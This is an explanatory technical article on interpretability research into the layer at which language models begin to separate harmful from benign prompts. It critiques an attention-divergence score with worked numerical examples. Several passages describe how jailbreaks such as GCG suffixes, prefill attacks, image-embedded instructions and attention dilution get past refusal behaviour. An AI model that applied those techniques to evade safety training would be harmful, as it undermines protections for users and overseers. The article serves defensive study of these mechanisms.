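# Finding the layer at which a transformer begins to separate harmful from benign prompts

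## What a layer does, and what it means for harmful intent to appear

The onset layer of harmful intent is the earliest layer at which a language model processes harmful prompts differently from benign ones, according to a chosen measure and rule. Language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, neural networks that pass a text through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, before producing the next word. A safety-trained model tends to decline certain requests, so two similarly worded requests can get opposite replies. Researchers have tried to find the layer at which the model begins to process such requests differently, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call the "sensitive onset layer" in *TraceRouter*. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations relate to its behaviour.

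"Harmful intent" here is a property of the prompt, assigned by a label. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) took their harmful prompts from public collections of dangerous requests such as AdvBench, and most of their benign ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They also included harmless questions that models tend to refuse because they resemble harmful ones. The label is a judgement about the prompt's wording, so it cannot show what the user wanted, since a crime novelist and a poisoner may type the same question. It also does not imply that the model has any intention.

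Much of the interest in this layer is practical. If a model already separates harmful from benign prompts halfway through its layers, a safety filter does not need to run the rest. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) tested this on the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B. A simple classifier of harmful behaviour by AI agents did best at layer 22, so the paper proposes dropping every layer above it. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, want to screen prompts before the model writes anything, and without a separate guard model, which takes up about 14 gigabytes at 7 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues intervene starting from the onset layer. They look there for internal features that respond to harmful content, trace the effects of those features through later layers, and suppress them.

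Another reason to find this layer is that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, can weaken safety training even when the new data are harmless. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured the share of 520 malicious questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data raised it from 5.77% to 44.42%. When they froze the layers they had identified as separating malicious from normal questions, it rose only to 9.62%. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) also aims to preserve safety, but uses the internal signal to adjust how strongly fine-tuning must hold the model to its original behaviour.

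### One prompt on its way through the stack

A matched pair is two prompts that differ only in the words that make one of them harmful, such as "How do I poison the guests?" and "How do I poison the rats?" Software first places each prompt inside a chat template, fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. It then splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In a typical 32-layer model, each vector has 4,096 entries.

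From here on every token keeps its own vector, and each layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. If hₙ is a token's hidden state, that is, its vector after layer n, then

hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + aₙ + mₙ

where aₙ is the contribution of the layer's attention module and mₙ that of its MLP, a small feed-forward network. Written out from the start, the hidden state after layer n is the original token vector plus everything that the modules have added so far:

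hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same decomposition, but omits the rescaling steps between modules for simplicity. In most models, the MLP works on the vector after attention has added its output. A few models, including GPT-J, run attention and the MLP in parallel.

Attention is the only part of the layer that carries information from one token to another. Each attention module consists of several heads working side by side. For every token a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them shorter vectors derived from the token's current hidden state. The head compares the query of token t with the key of token s and turns the result into an attention weight:

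weight of t on s = exp(qₜ·kₛ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(qₜ·kᵤ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The sum runs over all the tokens that t may attend to, so the weights t gives them add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average the values of those tokens, and a final matrix turns the average into a vector that is added to the hidden state of t.

In a decoder-only transformer, the design of today's chat models, a causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes the mask as a triangle, with every weight above the diagonal of the attention grid set to zero. In the matched pair, "guests" can attend to "poison" but not the reverse. So the hidden state of each token before the word that differs, including "poison", is exactly the same in both prompts at every layer.

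Elhage and colleagues also distinguish which tokens a head attends to from what information it moves from them, which matters when interpreting attention weights. Suppose a head at a later token gives a weight of 0.4 to "guests" in one prompt and 0.4 to "rats" in the other. The head moves different content in each prompt even though the weights are the same.

The MLP processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector to many more dimensions, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original size. It can enlarge or reshape a difference already present in that vector, but it cannot add one from other tokens in the prompt. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the first token of the reply.

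### Why so many studies read the last token

The final token of the input comes from the template and not from the user. In the template that Li and colleagues used, it is the colon after the word "Response". It therefore enters the first layer as the same vector whether the question concerns rats, guests or the weather. The MLPs cannot tell such prompts apart at that position unless something has reached it from other tokens, and only attention can bring it there. Any difference between two prompts in the hidden state of the last token must have arrived through attention, in this layer or an earlier one. (The starting vectors are exactly equal only in models that handle word order inside the attention module, as the Llama models do. Where a model adds a position vector at the start, prompts of different length differ a little from the outset.)

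This makes the last token a good place to look for a difference between harmful and benign prompts. It can also attend to the entire prompt, and the model predicts the first token of the reply from it. But a difference at the last token shows only that some information about the prompt has reached it, and that information could be about topic, length or style instead of harm. A researcher who compares chemistry questions labelled harmful with cookery questions labelled benign may therefore find the layer at which the last token begins to carry information about chemistry.

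Reading the very last token has a second weakness, because the resulting curve may track the coming refusal more closely than the harmfulness of the request. Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template that follows it. In the three chat models they studied, the states at the end of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the prompt was harmful, and those at the end of the template mainly by whether the model went on to refuse. The template tokens also affect behaviour: Llama-3-Instruct-8B refused 96.0% of harmful instructions with them and 58.9% without them. Reading the end of the instruction avoids some of this problem, but the token there varies between prompts. If one prompt ends in "guests" and another in "rats", their vectors already differ before the first layer processes them.

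### Four events that "first appears" can name

Claims that harmful intent "first appears" at some layer can refer to at least four different events. The table shows where each might occur when a 32-layer model processes the poisoning question. The layer numbers are invented.

| Event | What a researcher compares | First layer in the imagined run |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns differ | Attention weights in harmful and benign prompts | 4 |
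| Hidden states become distinguishable | Vectors from many harmful and benign prompts, sorted by a classifier | 9 |
| The difference influences later computation | A layer's output with the difference present and with it removed | 14 |
| Evidence for refusal enters the residual stream | Support for words such as "Sorry" against words such as "Sure" | 25 |

At layer 4, some attention heads give "poison" clearly more weight from "guests" than from "rats". The weights already differ at layer 1, because a different word has a different query and key. But a difference matters only if it exceeds what an innocent change of wording would cause, so Shi and colleagues subtract a background term from their attention score.

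By layer 9, the last token's hidden state contains enough information for a classifier to sort unseen prompts into harmful and benign. Published results differ on how early this happens. *Learning to Stay Safe* reports an AUROC of about 0.9 in early layers, which means that the classifier scored a random harmful prompt above a random benign one about nine times in ten. Mohammad and Bayazıt measured how far the last token's hidden state points along a harm direction learned for each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found values near zero up to roughly layer 8 and a steady rise after that. The two findings give different onset layers, but they are compatible because a very small difference can sort prompts well if it is consistent.

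The layer also depends on what counts as harm. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) examined the features active at several depths and associated layer 3 with single words and local cues, layer 7 with concrete harmful scenarios, layer 11 with harmful intent and deception, and layer 15 with broader breaches of safety policy. A method sensitive to the word "poison" would pick layer 3, well before features specific to a plan against the guests appear.

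Suppose next that the difference is in the residual stream from layer 9, but little depends on it until layer 14. This is possible because, as Elhage and colleagues note, information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. A classifier can detect the difference there whether or not the model uses it. To find out whether the model does use it, a researcher has to remove or replace the difference and see which later computations change. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) altered the output of attention modules in earlier layers, which shifted the model's final support for refusal. Much of that shift disappeared when they reset the later MLPs to their original outputs, so the early change had been acting largely through those MLPs.

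Refusal may come much later still, or not at all. Weng and colleagues track refusal by converting the hidden state at each layer into vocabulary scores and comparing the scores for refusal words with those for compliance words. In safety-trained models, most of the support for refusal appears in the later layers. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) likewise distinguishes heads that attend to harmful tokens in the input from heads that promote refusal while the model is generating its response. In a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request, the other events can all occur without a refusal. *SafeDepth* (2026) describes cases in which a classifier at layer 16 strongly identified the prompt as harmful, but whether the model refused still depended on a single later layer. Skipping one layer turned refusal into compliance for six prompt-layer pairs,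 which are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

The events also don't have to occur in the table's order. A head can carry different content under equal weights, so hidden states may become distinguishable before attention patterns differ markedly. A study of attention and a study of hidden states can then disagree about the same model without either being wrong.

### The common procedure

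Most studies follow the same five steps, whichever event they investigate. The work of Li and colleagues is a convenient example because it includes all five.

1. Choose the prompts. They took 100 malicious and 100 normal questions and put every one into the same template.
2. Measure every layer. At each layer they recorded the hidden state of the last token and compared prompts in randomly drawn pairs, 500 times for each type of pair. Some pairs joined two normal questions and others a normal and a malicious one.
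3. Draw a curve over depth. At each layer they took the average angle between the hidden states of a normal and a malicious question and subtracted the average angle between those of two normal questions. The subtraction matters, since any two questions drift apart as they pass through the stack. The curve stayed almost flat in the first layers, widened in the middle and then levelled off.
4. Pick a layer, or a range. They began with the stretch from the appearance of the gap to its first levelling off. Then they moved both ends of the range, multiplied the weights inside it by a constant and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refused. For Llama-2-7b-chat the count peaked with layers 6 to 14.
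5. Test the choice. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, multiplying the weights of layers 7 to 12 by 1.2 cut the number of malicious questions that the model was inclined to answer from 29 to 9. The fine-tuning experiment, in which they froze the chosen layers, was a further test.

Each step can be done in more than one way. Mohammad and Bayazıt define onset as the first layer at which a prompt's score passes a threshold, whereas Shi and colleagues take the first local peak of their attention score. These rules can return different layers for the same curve, because a score can pass the threshold before it peaks. The testing step varies even more. Li and colleagues scaled weights both to set the boundaries of their range and to provide evidence that the range matters, so the freezing experiment is the more independent check. However, it tests a block of layers, so it does not establish whether anything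 in particular happens at the layer where the gap first opens. That layer need not be the block's lower edge. For Llama-2-7b-chat, Li and colleagues moved the lower edge from layer 9 to layer 6 based on refusal counts.

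## The attention-divergence score, step by step

Shi and colleagues look for the event at the top of that table, a difference in attention patterns. Their score measures what they call "attention divergence", and its first local peak marks the onset layer. They presented the method at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### Three groups of tokens

The score needs N matched pairs, such as "a violent man in a park" and "a cheerful man in a park". Someone then has to sort the tokens into three groups:

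- sensitive modifiers, the words that make the prompt harmful ("violent");
- target nouns, the things those words describe ("man");
- the rest ("a", "in", "a" and "park").

The reasoning is that "violent" alone just names a quality. The model represents the caption as describing a violent man only once attention has connected "violent" to "man". If a layer encodes the harmful meaning, attention between the modifier and the noun should be prominent there.

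The matched pairs are a strength of this design. Both prompts in a pair have the same topic, grammar and length, so the score can't reflect a difference in topic, as it could if the harmful prompts were about chemistry and the benign ones about cookery. The score also takes little compute, needing only two runs of the model per pair. It requires no training, so there is no probe that could fit an accidental feature of the data.

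### The three formulas

Write M for the set of sensitive modifiers, T for the target nouns and R for the remaining tokens. The first formula gives the sensitive attention, SA, at layer l:

SA(l) = (1 / (|M|·|T|)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(l)

Here i runs over the modifiers, j runs over the nouns, and Aᵢⱼ(l) is the attention weight between modifier i and noun j, averaged over the heads in the layer. With one modifier and one noun, SA is that averaged weight. Shi and colleagues compute SA from the harmful prompt only.

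The second formula is for the contextual disturbance, CD, which compares the two prompts:

CD(l) = (1 / |R|) · Σₜ ‖ rowₜ(l) in the harmful prompt − rowₜ(l) in the benign prompt ‖₁

The row of token t is the list of weights that t gives to every token it may attend to. The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the L1 distance: subtract the two lists entry by entry, drop the minus signs and add up. CD is the average of this distance over the remaining tokens. (*TraceRouter* prints the layer symbol as the running index of this sum. In the follow-up, *TraceRouter++*, Shi and colleagues correct it so that the sum runs over tokens.)

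The third formula, the sensitivity score SS, averages the difference over all N pairs:

SS(l) = (1 / N) · Σₖ ( SAₖ(l) − CDₖ(l) )

Shi and colleagues subtract CD because they worry that SA could rise through a general reshuffling of attention, with no special link between the modifier and the noun. A token's attention weights must add up to one, so changing a single word disturbs attention well beyond that word. If "park" gives "cheerful" less weight than it gave "violent", it must give more to something else. Subtracting CD is meant to remove this effect. A layer therefore scores high when the modifier and the noun are strongly linked and attention in the rest of the sentence is much the same in both prompts.

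### One pair worked by hand

The weights below are invented. The example leaves out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and treats SA as the weight from "man" to "violent".

In the harmful prompt, "man" can attend to "a", "violent" and itself. Suppose its attention weights on them at layer 2 are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. Then SA is 0.20.

For CD, start with the word "in". In the harmful prompt it gives "a", "violent", "man" and itself the weights 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. In the benign prompt the corresponding weights are 0.44, 0.14, 0.22 and 0.20. The distance is 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.12. The other remaining tokens go the same way:

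| Remaining token | Distance at layer 2 | Distance at layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| first "a" | 0 | 0 |
| "in" | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| second "a" | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| "park" | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Average (CD) | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The first "a" comes before the word that differs, so its distance is always zero.

The score at layer 2 is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. Suppose that at layer 3 "man" gives "violent" a weight of 0.45. The score there is 0.45 − 0.12 = 0.33. If a second pair, about a bloody and a sunny hotel room, scores 0.06 and 0.29 at the same layers, the averages over the two pairs are 0.08 and 0.31. Layer 3 is the onset layer if the average at layer 4 is lower.

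### Layer 3 of a caption encoder

The only onset layer that *TraceRouter* gives by number also happens to be layer 3. It belongs to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that generates images from captions. The model has a text encoder, which turns the caption into vectors, and a separate denoising network, which uses those vectors to produce the picture. *TraceRouter* does not say which part's layers Shi and colleagues counted, but its details point to the text encoder. The paper reports results for layers 1 to 12. It also uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a layer's activity into more interpretable features. The autoencoder's width is 3,072, which the paper calls an expansion by a factor of four. That implies vectors with 768 entries, the width of the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

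In *TraceRouter++*, Shi and colleagues confirm that the attention weights come from the frozen text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 and that the layer number counts its 12 transformer blocks. CLIP is trained to match captions with images, and its text encoder doesn't generate replies, so it cannot refuse a prompt. The best-documented onset layer in this line of work is therefore a quarter of the way through a small text encoder, and it comes from work on keeping nudity and violence out of images. It is not a finding about chat models, so we can't infer from it that a 32-layer chat model begins to separate harmful from benign prompts at layer 8.

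### The direction of attention

The paper's wording of the first formula has a problem. Shi and colleagues define SA as the mean attention "from" the modifiers "to" the nouns, with the modifier as the first index. By the usual convention, the first index is the row, which belongs to the token that attends, so SA would be the weight with which "violent" attends to "man".

Under a causal mask that weight is zero, because "violent" comes before "man". *TIE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how image generators attach attributes to objects, notes that CLIP's text encoder has such a mask. So SA would be zero in every head of every layer for any caption in which the adjective precedes the noun, as is normal in English.

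If SA were zero, SS would equal −CD and still produce a curve. A local peak would mark a layer where the background disturbance is briefly small, so a clean peak is not evidence that SA contributed anything.

More likely, the wording or the indexing is loose. "From the modifier to the noun" may describe the flow of information, which does run that way when the noun attends to the modifier. There is a small hint of this in the second formula, where the paper calls the attention matrix "row-normalized". If rows belong to the attending tokens, each row already sums to one and normalising changes nothing. Normalising has a purpose only if the columns belong to the attending tokens, and then the printed indices pick out the weight that the noun gives to the modifier, as in the worked example. But that reading would also change CD, whose rows would then list the attention each remaining token receives.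 *TraceRouter++* cleans up other symbols but keeps the same direction in its wording, so neither paper resolves the question, though the code that *TraceRouter* promises would.

Reversing the indices fixes the problem for "a violent man" but causes it for "a man covered in blood", where the sensitive word comes after the noun, so the noun cannot attend to it. A set of prompts that mixes the two orders would therefore average real weights with forced zeros whichever way the matrix is stored. The simple fix is to use the later word's attention weight on the earlier one.

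### What the score leaves out of the comparison

Even if the direction is right, a more serious weakness is that SA comes from the harmful prompt alone. The formula does not include how much attention "man" gives to "cheerful".

Suppose that at layer 3 in the worked pair, "man" gives "cheerful" a weight of 0.43, compared with 0.45 for "violent". If we score the benign prompt as if it were the sensitive one, CD stays at 0.12 because the distance between two rows is the same in either order. The benign prompt's score is then 0.43 − 0.12 = 0.31, nearly as high as the sensitive prompt's 0.33. This measure therefore also gives "cheerful" an onset layer, which may well be the same as the one for "violent".

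"Attention divergence" is an odd name for this score, because it compares the two prompts only in CD, where a larger divergence lowers the score.

This matters because ordinary adjectives and nouns also show strong attention in CLIP. Hong and colleagues compared correct pairs (brown and boat) with incorrect ones (brown and cat) in harmless prompts that name more than one object, such as "a brown boat and a blue cat". In the first attention layer, the weight between the two words separated correct from incorrect pairs with an AUROC of 0.980 for CLIP-L, the encoder type that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses.

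Much of that separation came from distance, because an adjective usually stands next to its own noun. When Hong and colleagues removed the effect of distance statistically, the AUROC fell to 0.648. When they compared correct pairs with incorrect pairs the same distance apart, it was 0.634. A high attention weight between "violent" and "man" could therefore reflect that the words are neighbours, that one grammatically describes the other, or that the combination is harmful, and SA adds these effects together.

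Moving "violent man" from the start of a long caption to its end could also plausibly change SA, even though the meaning stays the same. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) measured attention from the output token in the last layer of CLIP-type text encoders, before the weights are scaled to sum to one, and found that the earliest positions in the text got the most on average. This measurement doesn't show whether attention from nouns in earlier layers also favors early positions.

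CD only partly corrects for this. It removes changes in attention that differ between the two prompts at a given layer, but not changes from one layer to the next that both prompts share. Suppose that at layer 3 every token, in both prompts, shifts weight from the first word to its nearest neighbour. "Man" now gives much more weight to "violent", and SA jumps. In the benign prompt, "man" also gives much more weight to "cheerful", so the rows of the remaining tokens stay alike and CD hardly moves. The score rises sharply at layer 3 for a reason unrelated to harm. Such shared changes are a particular worry because the method finds the onset by comparing layers.

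CD may also subtract some of what a researcher wants to find. If the model has encoded that the caption is about violence, later words such as "park" might well attend to "violent" more than they would to "cheerful". The formula treats this extra attention as background noise. The problem is worse in a chat model, because the template tokens after the prompt would presumably be counted among the rest. Those tokens gather information from the whole request, and the more strongly they attend to the harmful word, the lower the score.

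The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Hong and colleagues blocked attention to selected words in CLIP's first layer and generated images from the result. Blocking function words such as "a" and "and" moved the encoder's output 8.4 times as far as blocking the attribute word, but it raised the share of images missing the requested concept by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 58.5 points for the attribute word. CD averages over function words like these ("a", "in") and subtracts every change at full weight.

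A direct remedy for the missing comparison is to subtract the benign prompt's sensitive attention:

D(l) = SA(l) in the harmful prompt − SA(l) in the benign prompt

With matched pairs, this removes most of the effect of distance, grammar and position, since "violent" and "cheerful" have the same position and grammatical role. It also removes changes between layers that both prompts share. The remaining difference could still reflect how common each word is, or how often it occurs next to "man", so a careful study would also include pairs of two harmless adjectives to see how large D gets without a difference in harmfulness.

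Other evidence on CLIP suggests that such a baseline could change how one reads layer 3. Hong and colleagues found that blocking an attribute at a middle layer, instead of the first, raised the rate of missing concepts by just 1.0 point, so for colours and similar attributes most of the connecting apparently happens in the first layer. By contrast, *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) traced the causal effect of words such as "not" through a CLIP text encoder and found that the effect stayed almost entirely at the position of the negation through layer 3 (counting the embeddings as layer 0). Harmless words therefore differ in how early they influence the rest of the sentence. A peak at layer 3 would be evidence about harm only if comparable harmless adjectives did not peak there too.

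### A weight minus a distance

SA and CD are also on different scales, and the formula subtracts one from the other without rescaling either. SA is an average of weights, so it cannot exceed 1. CD is a distance between two lists that each sum to 1, and it can reach 2 when a token puts all its weight on one word in the harmful prompt and on a different word in the benign prompt.

That can determine which layer is selected. We can add an invented layer 4 to the worked example, with an SA of 0.50, a CD of 0.20 and a weight of 0.30 from "man" to "cheerful". At layer 2, we set the weight on "cheerful" to 0.19.

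| Layer | SA | CD | SS = SA − CD | SA − ½ CD | SA harmful − SA benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The published formula peaks at layer 3. With total variation distance, a standard measure that equals half the L1 distance and runs from 0 to 1 as an attention weight does, the curve is still rising at layer 3. The direct comparison with the benign prompt shows almost nothing until layer 4. So for the same model and prompts, the onset is at layer 3 under the published formula and no earlier than layer 4 under two other conventions that are at least as reasonable.

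Prompt length makes the mismatch worse. A noun that spreads its attention evenly gives each word 0.33 at position 3 but only 0.02 at position 50. Real attention is far from even, but the weights still have to sum to 1 over more tokens, so SA tends to shrink as prompts get longer. Having several modifiers also lowers SA. If each noun attends to the modifiers, its weights on them sum to at most 1, so with four modifiers SA cannot exceed 0.25. The average also includes pairs that do not belong together. In "a violent man with a bloody knife", it counts "violent" with "knife", and it counts "bloody" with "man", a pair whose weight the mask forces to zero.

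CD may also shrink in long prompts, because one changed word has less influence among many, but it need not shrink in proportion to SA. Where SA becomes very small, the score is again close to −CD, and the location of its peak depends mostly on where CD is lowest.

The result also depends on which tokens count as "the rest". CLIP pads every caption to 77 tokens. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that the encoder does not mask this padding, so the padding positions take in information from the caption. If each word in "a violent man in a park" is one token, the caption takes up eight positions, including the start and end markers, and the other 69 are padding. If the padding counted as part of the rest, it would make up 69 of those 75 tokens, and CD would almost entirely measure how padding behaves. Shi and colleagues do not say whether they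 exclude it.

Averaging over heads can also hide a change in a single head. The CLIP text encoder has 12 heads in each layer. If one of them specialises in linking dangerous adjectives to people and raises its weight from 0.10 to 0.90 while the other 11 stay the same, the average rises by 0.8 / 12, or about 0.07. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 heads per layer, the same change would add only 0.025, less than the gap between layers 3 and 4 in the table above, and small drops in the other heads could cancel it. The average is less noisy than any single head, and a model might well spread this work over many heads. But if only one or two heads do the linking, as is often the case for specialised tasks in transformers, the averaged score could miss the layer where it happens.

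### From captions to requests and jailbreaks

Shi and colleagues present the method as suitable for any transformer-based model. They tested it on the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.4, FLUX.1 Dev, the multilingual AltDiffusion, and Show-o2, which handles both images and text. They also tested it on two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and on two that also accept images, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. *TraceRouter++* adds a third model of that last kind, DeepSeek-VL2.

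The token groups suit image captions much better than requests to a chatbot. A caption is short and usually consists of things and their attributes, so replacing one adjective produces a benign twin. In "How do I poison the guests?", the dangerous word is a verb. If we treat "poison" as the modifier and "guests" as the target, the benign twin, "How do I poison the rats?", has the same modifier and a different target. SA would then measure the link between "poison" and "guests" without comparing it to the link between "poison" and "rats", which may be equally strong.

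Requiring equal length is also a practical obstacle. CD subtracts two rows entry by entry, so both prompts need the same number of tokens in the same order. Even a one-word swap can break this if the tokenizer splits one of the words in two. For captions, a researcher can try a different substitute word. But a jailbreak may run to hundreds of tokens of role-play and instructions, and it has no obvious benign version of the same length that lines up word for word.

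The formula has nothing useful to measure in some of the attacks that the papers test. GCG, an automated attack, appends a string of optimised tokens that often reads as gibberish and has no meaningful modifiers or nouns. A prefill attack puts a compliant opening into the model's reply, so the text that makes the attack work is outside the user's request. In FigStep, a test for models that accept images, the harmful instruction is written inside a picture, and the accompanying text only asks the model to fill in a list.

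Shi and colleagues may not have computed the score on such prompts. They could reasonably have found each onset layer with simple sentences and then tested the defence on harder material. But they don't describe the matched pairs they used for the language models, say how many there were or explain how they sorted the tokens. *TraceRouter* says that the method detects the onset layer "dynamically", but neither paper's text states which layer it detected in Llama, Mistral or any of the models that accept images. Readers therefore can't compare those layers with the ones that hidden-state studies report for the same models.

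The defence built on the detected layers did well in the papers' jailbreak tests, which is evidence that those layers are good places to intervene from. It is weaker evidence for the formula, because TraceRouter's later steps search separately for features that respond to harmful prompts. Those steps could succeed from a layer even if its score reflected something other than the separation of harmful from benign prompts.

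In *TraceRouter*, Shi and colleagues note that they studied only safety tasks, where harmful content tends to form fairly distinct circuits, and leave open whether the approach would work for reasoning, knowledge retrieval or creative writing. In *TraceRouter++*, they add that the defence is much weaker against attackers who optimise their prompts against the defended model. Neither paper's list of limitations includes the direction of attention, the missing benign comparison or the sorting of tokens in a long request.

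## Other ways to compare attention, and what attention weights can show

Shi and colleagues built their own score, but there are standard methods for comparing two attention rows. These methods all treat a row as a probability distribution, a list of non-negative numbers that add up to one.

### Three numbers for one pair of rows

The following invented weights show how one head might spread attention from the last word of "how to poison guests" and of "how to poison rats". They leave out special tokens.

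| Attention from | "how" | "to" | "poison" | itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "guests" (row p) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| "rats" (row q) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Total variation distance is half the L1 distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ · (0.125 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 0) = 0.25

It equals the share of weight that would have to move to turn one row into the other. Here a quarter of the weight moves from "how" and "to" onto "poison".

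Jensen-Shannon divergence builds on an older quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ m) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

KL divergence can change when the two rows swap places, and it is infinite if the second row has a zero where the first does not. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by taking the KL divergence of each row from the average of the two rows, m, and then averaging the two values. In the example, m is (0.1875, 0.1875, 0.375, 0.25) and both KL values are about 0.061 bits, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is also about 0.061 bits, on a scale from 0 to 1.

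The two measures can rank layers differently, because Jensen-Shannon divergence is more sensitive to changes in small weights. In a row of two tokens, raising a weight from 0 to 0.05 produces a Jensen-Shannon divergence about 14 times as large as raising it from 0.45 to 0.50. The total variation distance is the same for both changes.

Entropy describes a single row, and measures how evenly the weight is spread:

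H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

The row for "guests" has an entropy of 1.75 bits, and the row for "rats" has 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens. Dividing by that maximum gives 0.875 and 1, which makes rows of different lengths comparable. But entropy doesn't depend on which tokens get the weight. If the row for "guests" put half its weight on "how" and an eighth on "poison", its entropy would still be 1.75 bits, but its total variation distance from the original row would be 0.375.

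All three apply to a single row of attention weights, and a model has one row for every token in every head. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads. How a study combines the results from these rows determines whether it can identify a layer.

### Heatmaps and sensitivities

The simplest way to keep the layers separate is to plot the attention in each one. In their 2024 work on safety layers, Li and colleagues did this with heatmaps for Llama-2-7b-chat and Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct. Each row is a layer, each column is a token of the question, and darker cells show more attention. They compared harmful questions such as "How to rob a bank" with harmless ones such as "Who is the president of America". Before the safety layers, attention fell mainly on function words such as "how" and "the". Within the safety layers (6 to 14 in Llama-2, 11 to 15 in Phi-3), it shifted gradually towards words that carry the meaning,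 and after them it stayed on the key phrases.

Li and colleagues took this as support for three stages: preliminary processing of the sentence, detection of malicious intent, and then semantic analysis. The heatmaps are weak evidence for the second stage. The same progression appears in harmful and harmless questions, so it describes how these models process questions in general. Li and colleagues also judged only a handful of examples by eye, without a measurement to compare the two groups.

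The order of the stages is also odd, because a model would seem to need to analyse what a sentence means before it could detect malicious intent. Part of the case for a late semantic stage comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues replaced the second half of the layers in the base model Llama-3-8B with those of its instruct version. The average quality score of its answers to 100 malicious questions rose from 1.88 to 3.19 out of 5. Replacing the first half instead gave 2.03. This connects the later layers with writing a coherent answer, which is different from understanding the question.

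A heatmap shows how a model distributed its attention, but not how easily that distribution could have changed. Tong, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *CoT is Not the Chain of Truth*, measured this sensitivity in three reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They asked the models to write fake news and labelled each chain of thought as safe or unsafe. Roughly 80% were unsafe, including some that ended in a refusal.

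Their tool is the Jacobian of the softmax, the function that turns a head's raw scores into weights:

J = diag(p) − p·pᵀ

Each entry is the rate at which the weight on token i changes as the raw score of token j rises. It equals pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) when i and j are the same token and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise. In the row for "guests", raising the score of "poison" by 0.1 adds about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 to its weight. In a head where the weight on "poison" is already 0.99, the same change would add only about 0.001.

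Tong and colleagues reduce this matrix to three numbers per head. Stability is the largest response to a small change in the scores, geometry is how consistent the most sensitive direction is across prompts, and energy is how much the response concentrates in a few directions. They report that the critical steps in determining where information goes occur in a few neighbouring middle layers.

However, part of that finding comes from the design. They first chose the three neighbouring layers in which the last token's hidden states differed most between safe and unsafe cases, and then analysed only the heads in those layers. The heads they identified therefore had to lie in neighbouring layers, and hidden states determined which layers those were. (As printed, the formula for this step maximises a cosine similarity, which falls as vectors move apart. Maximising an angle, the measure Li and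 colleagues use, would make sense.) The Jacobian of a row depends only on p, so it can bring out a property of the weights that a heatmap hides, but it adds no information about the content a head moves.

### The same request in different surroundings

If attention reflects the harm in a request, it should change little when only the surrounding text or the style changes. Several studies are relevant because they keep the request the same and vary the rest.

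Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention the last token of the prompt gives to a harmful request as a jailbreak is built around it. For every head in every layer, they divided this by the attention the same request receives on its own. In Gemma2-9B-It, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of an automated attack to about 0.3 at the end, and three other models showed the same pattern. Some decline is unavoidable in a longer prompt, but the amount of added text was the same at the start and the end, so length can't explain this fall.

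The request is as harmful at the end of the attack as at the start, but a score based on attention to the harmful words would drop. An onset layer found with simple prompts therefore may not apply to a jailbreak that contains the same request.

Bao, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PADD*, use this dependence on context to detect jailbreaks. They run each prompt twice, once as it is and once behind a fixed instruction to refuse harmful requests. They average the attention weights over all heads and layers and remove the columns that belong to the instruction. Two numbers then describe how the instruction changed the attention within the user's prompt:

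- K, the KL divergence between the two rows of the last token;
- H, the average absolute change in normalised entropy, taken over the tokens of the prompt.

The detector flags a prompt if K/H exceeds a threshold, which Bao and colleagues set separately for each model. A high ratio means the instruction shifted the last token's attention a lot but barely changed how concentrated attention was elsewhere.

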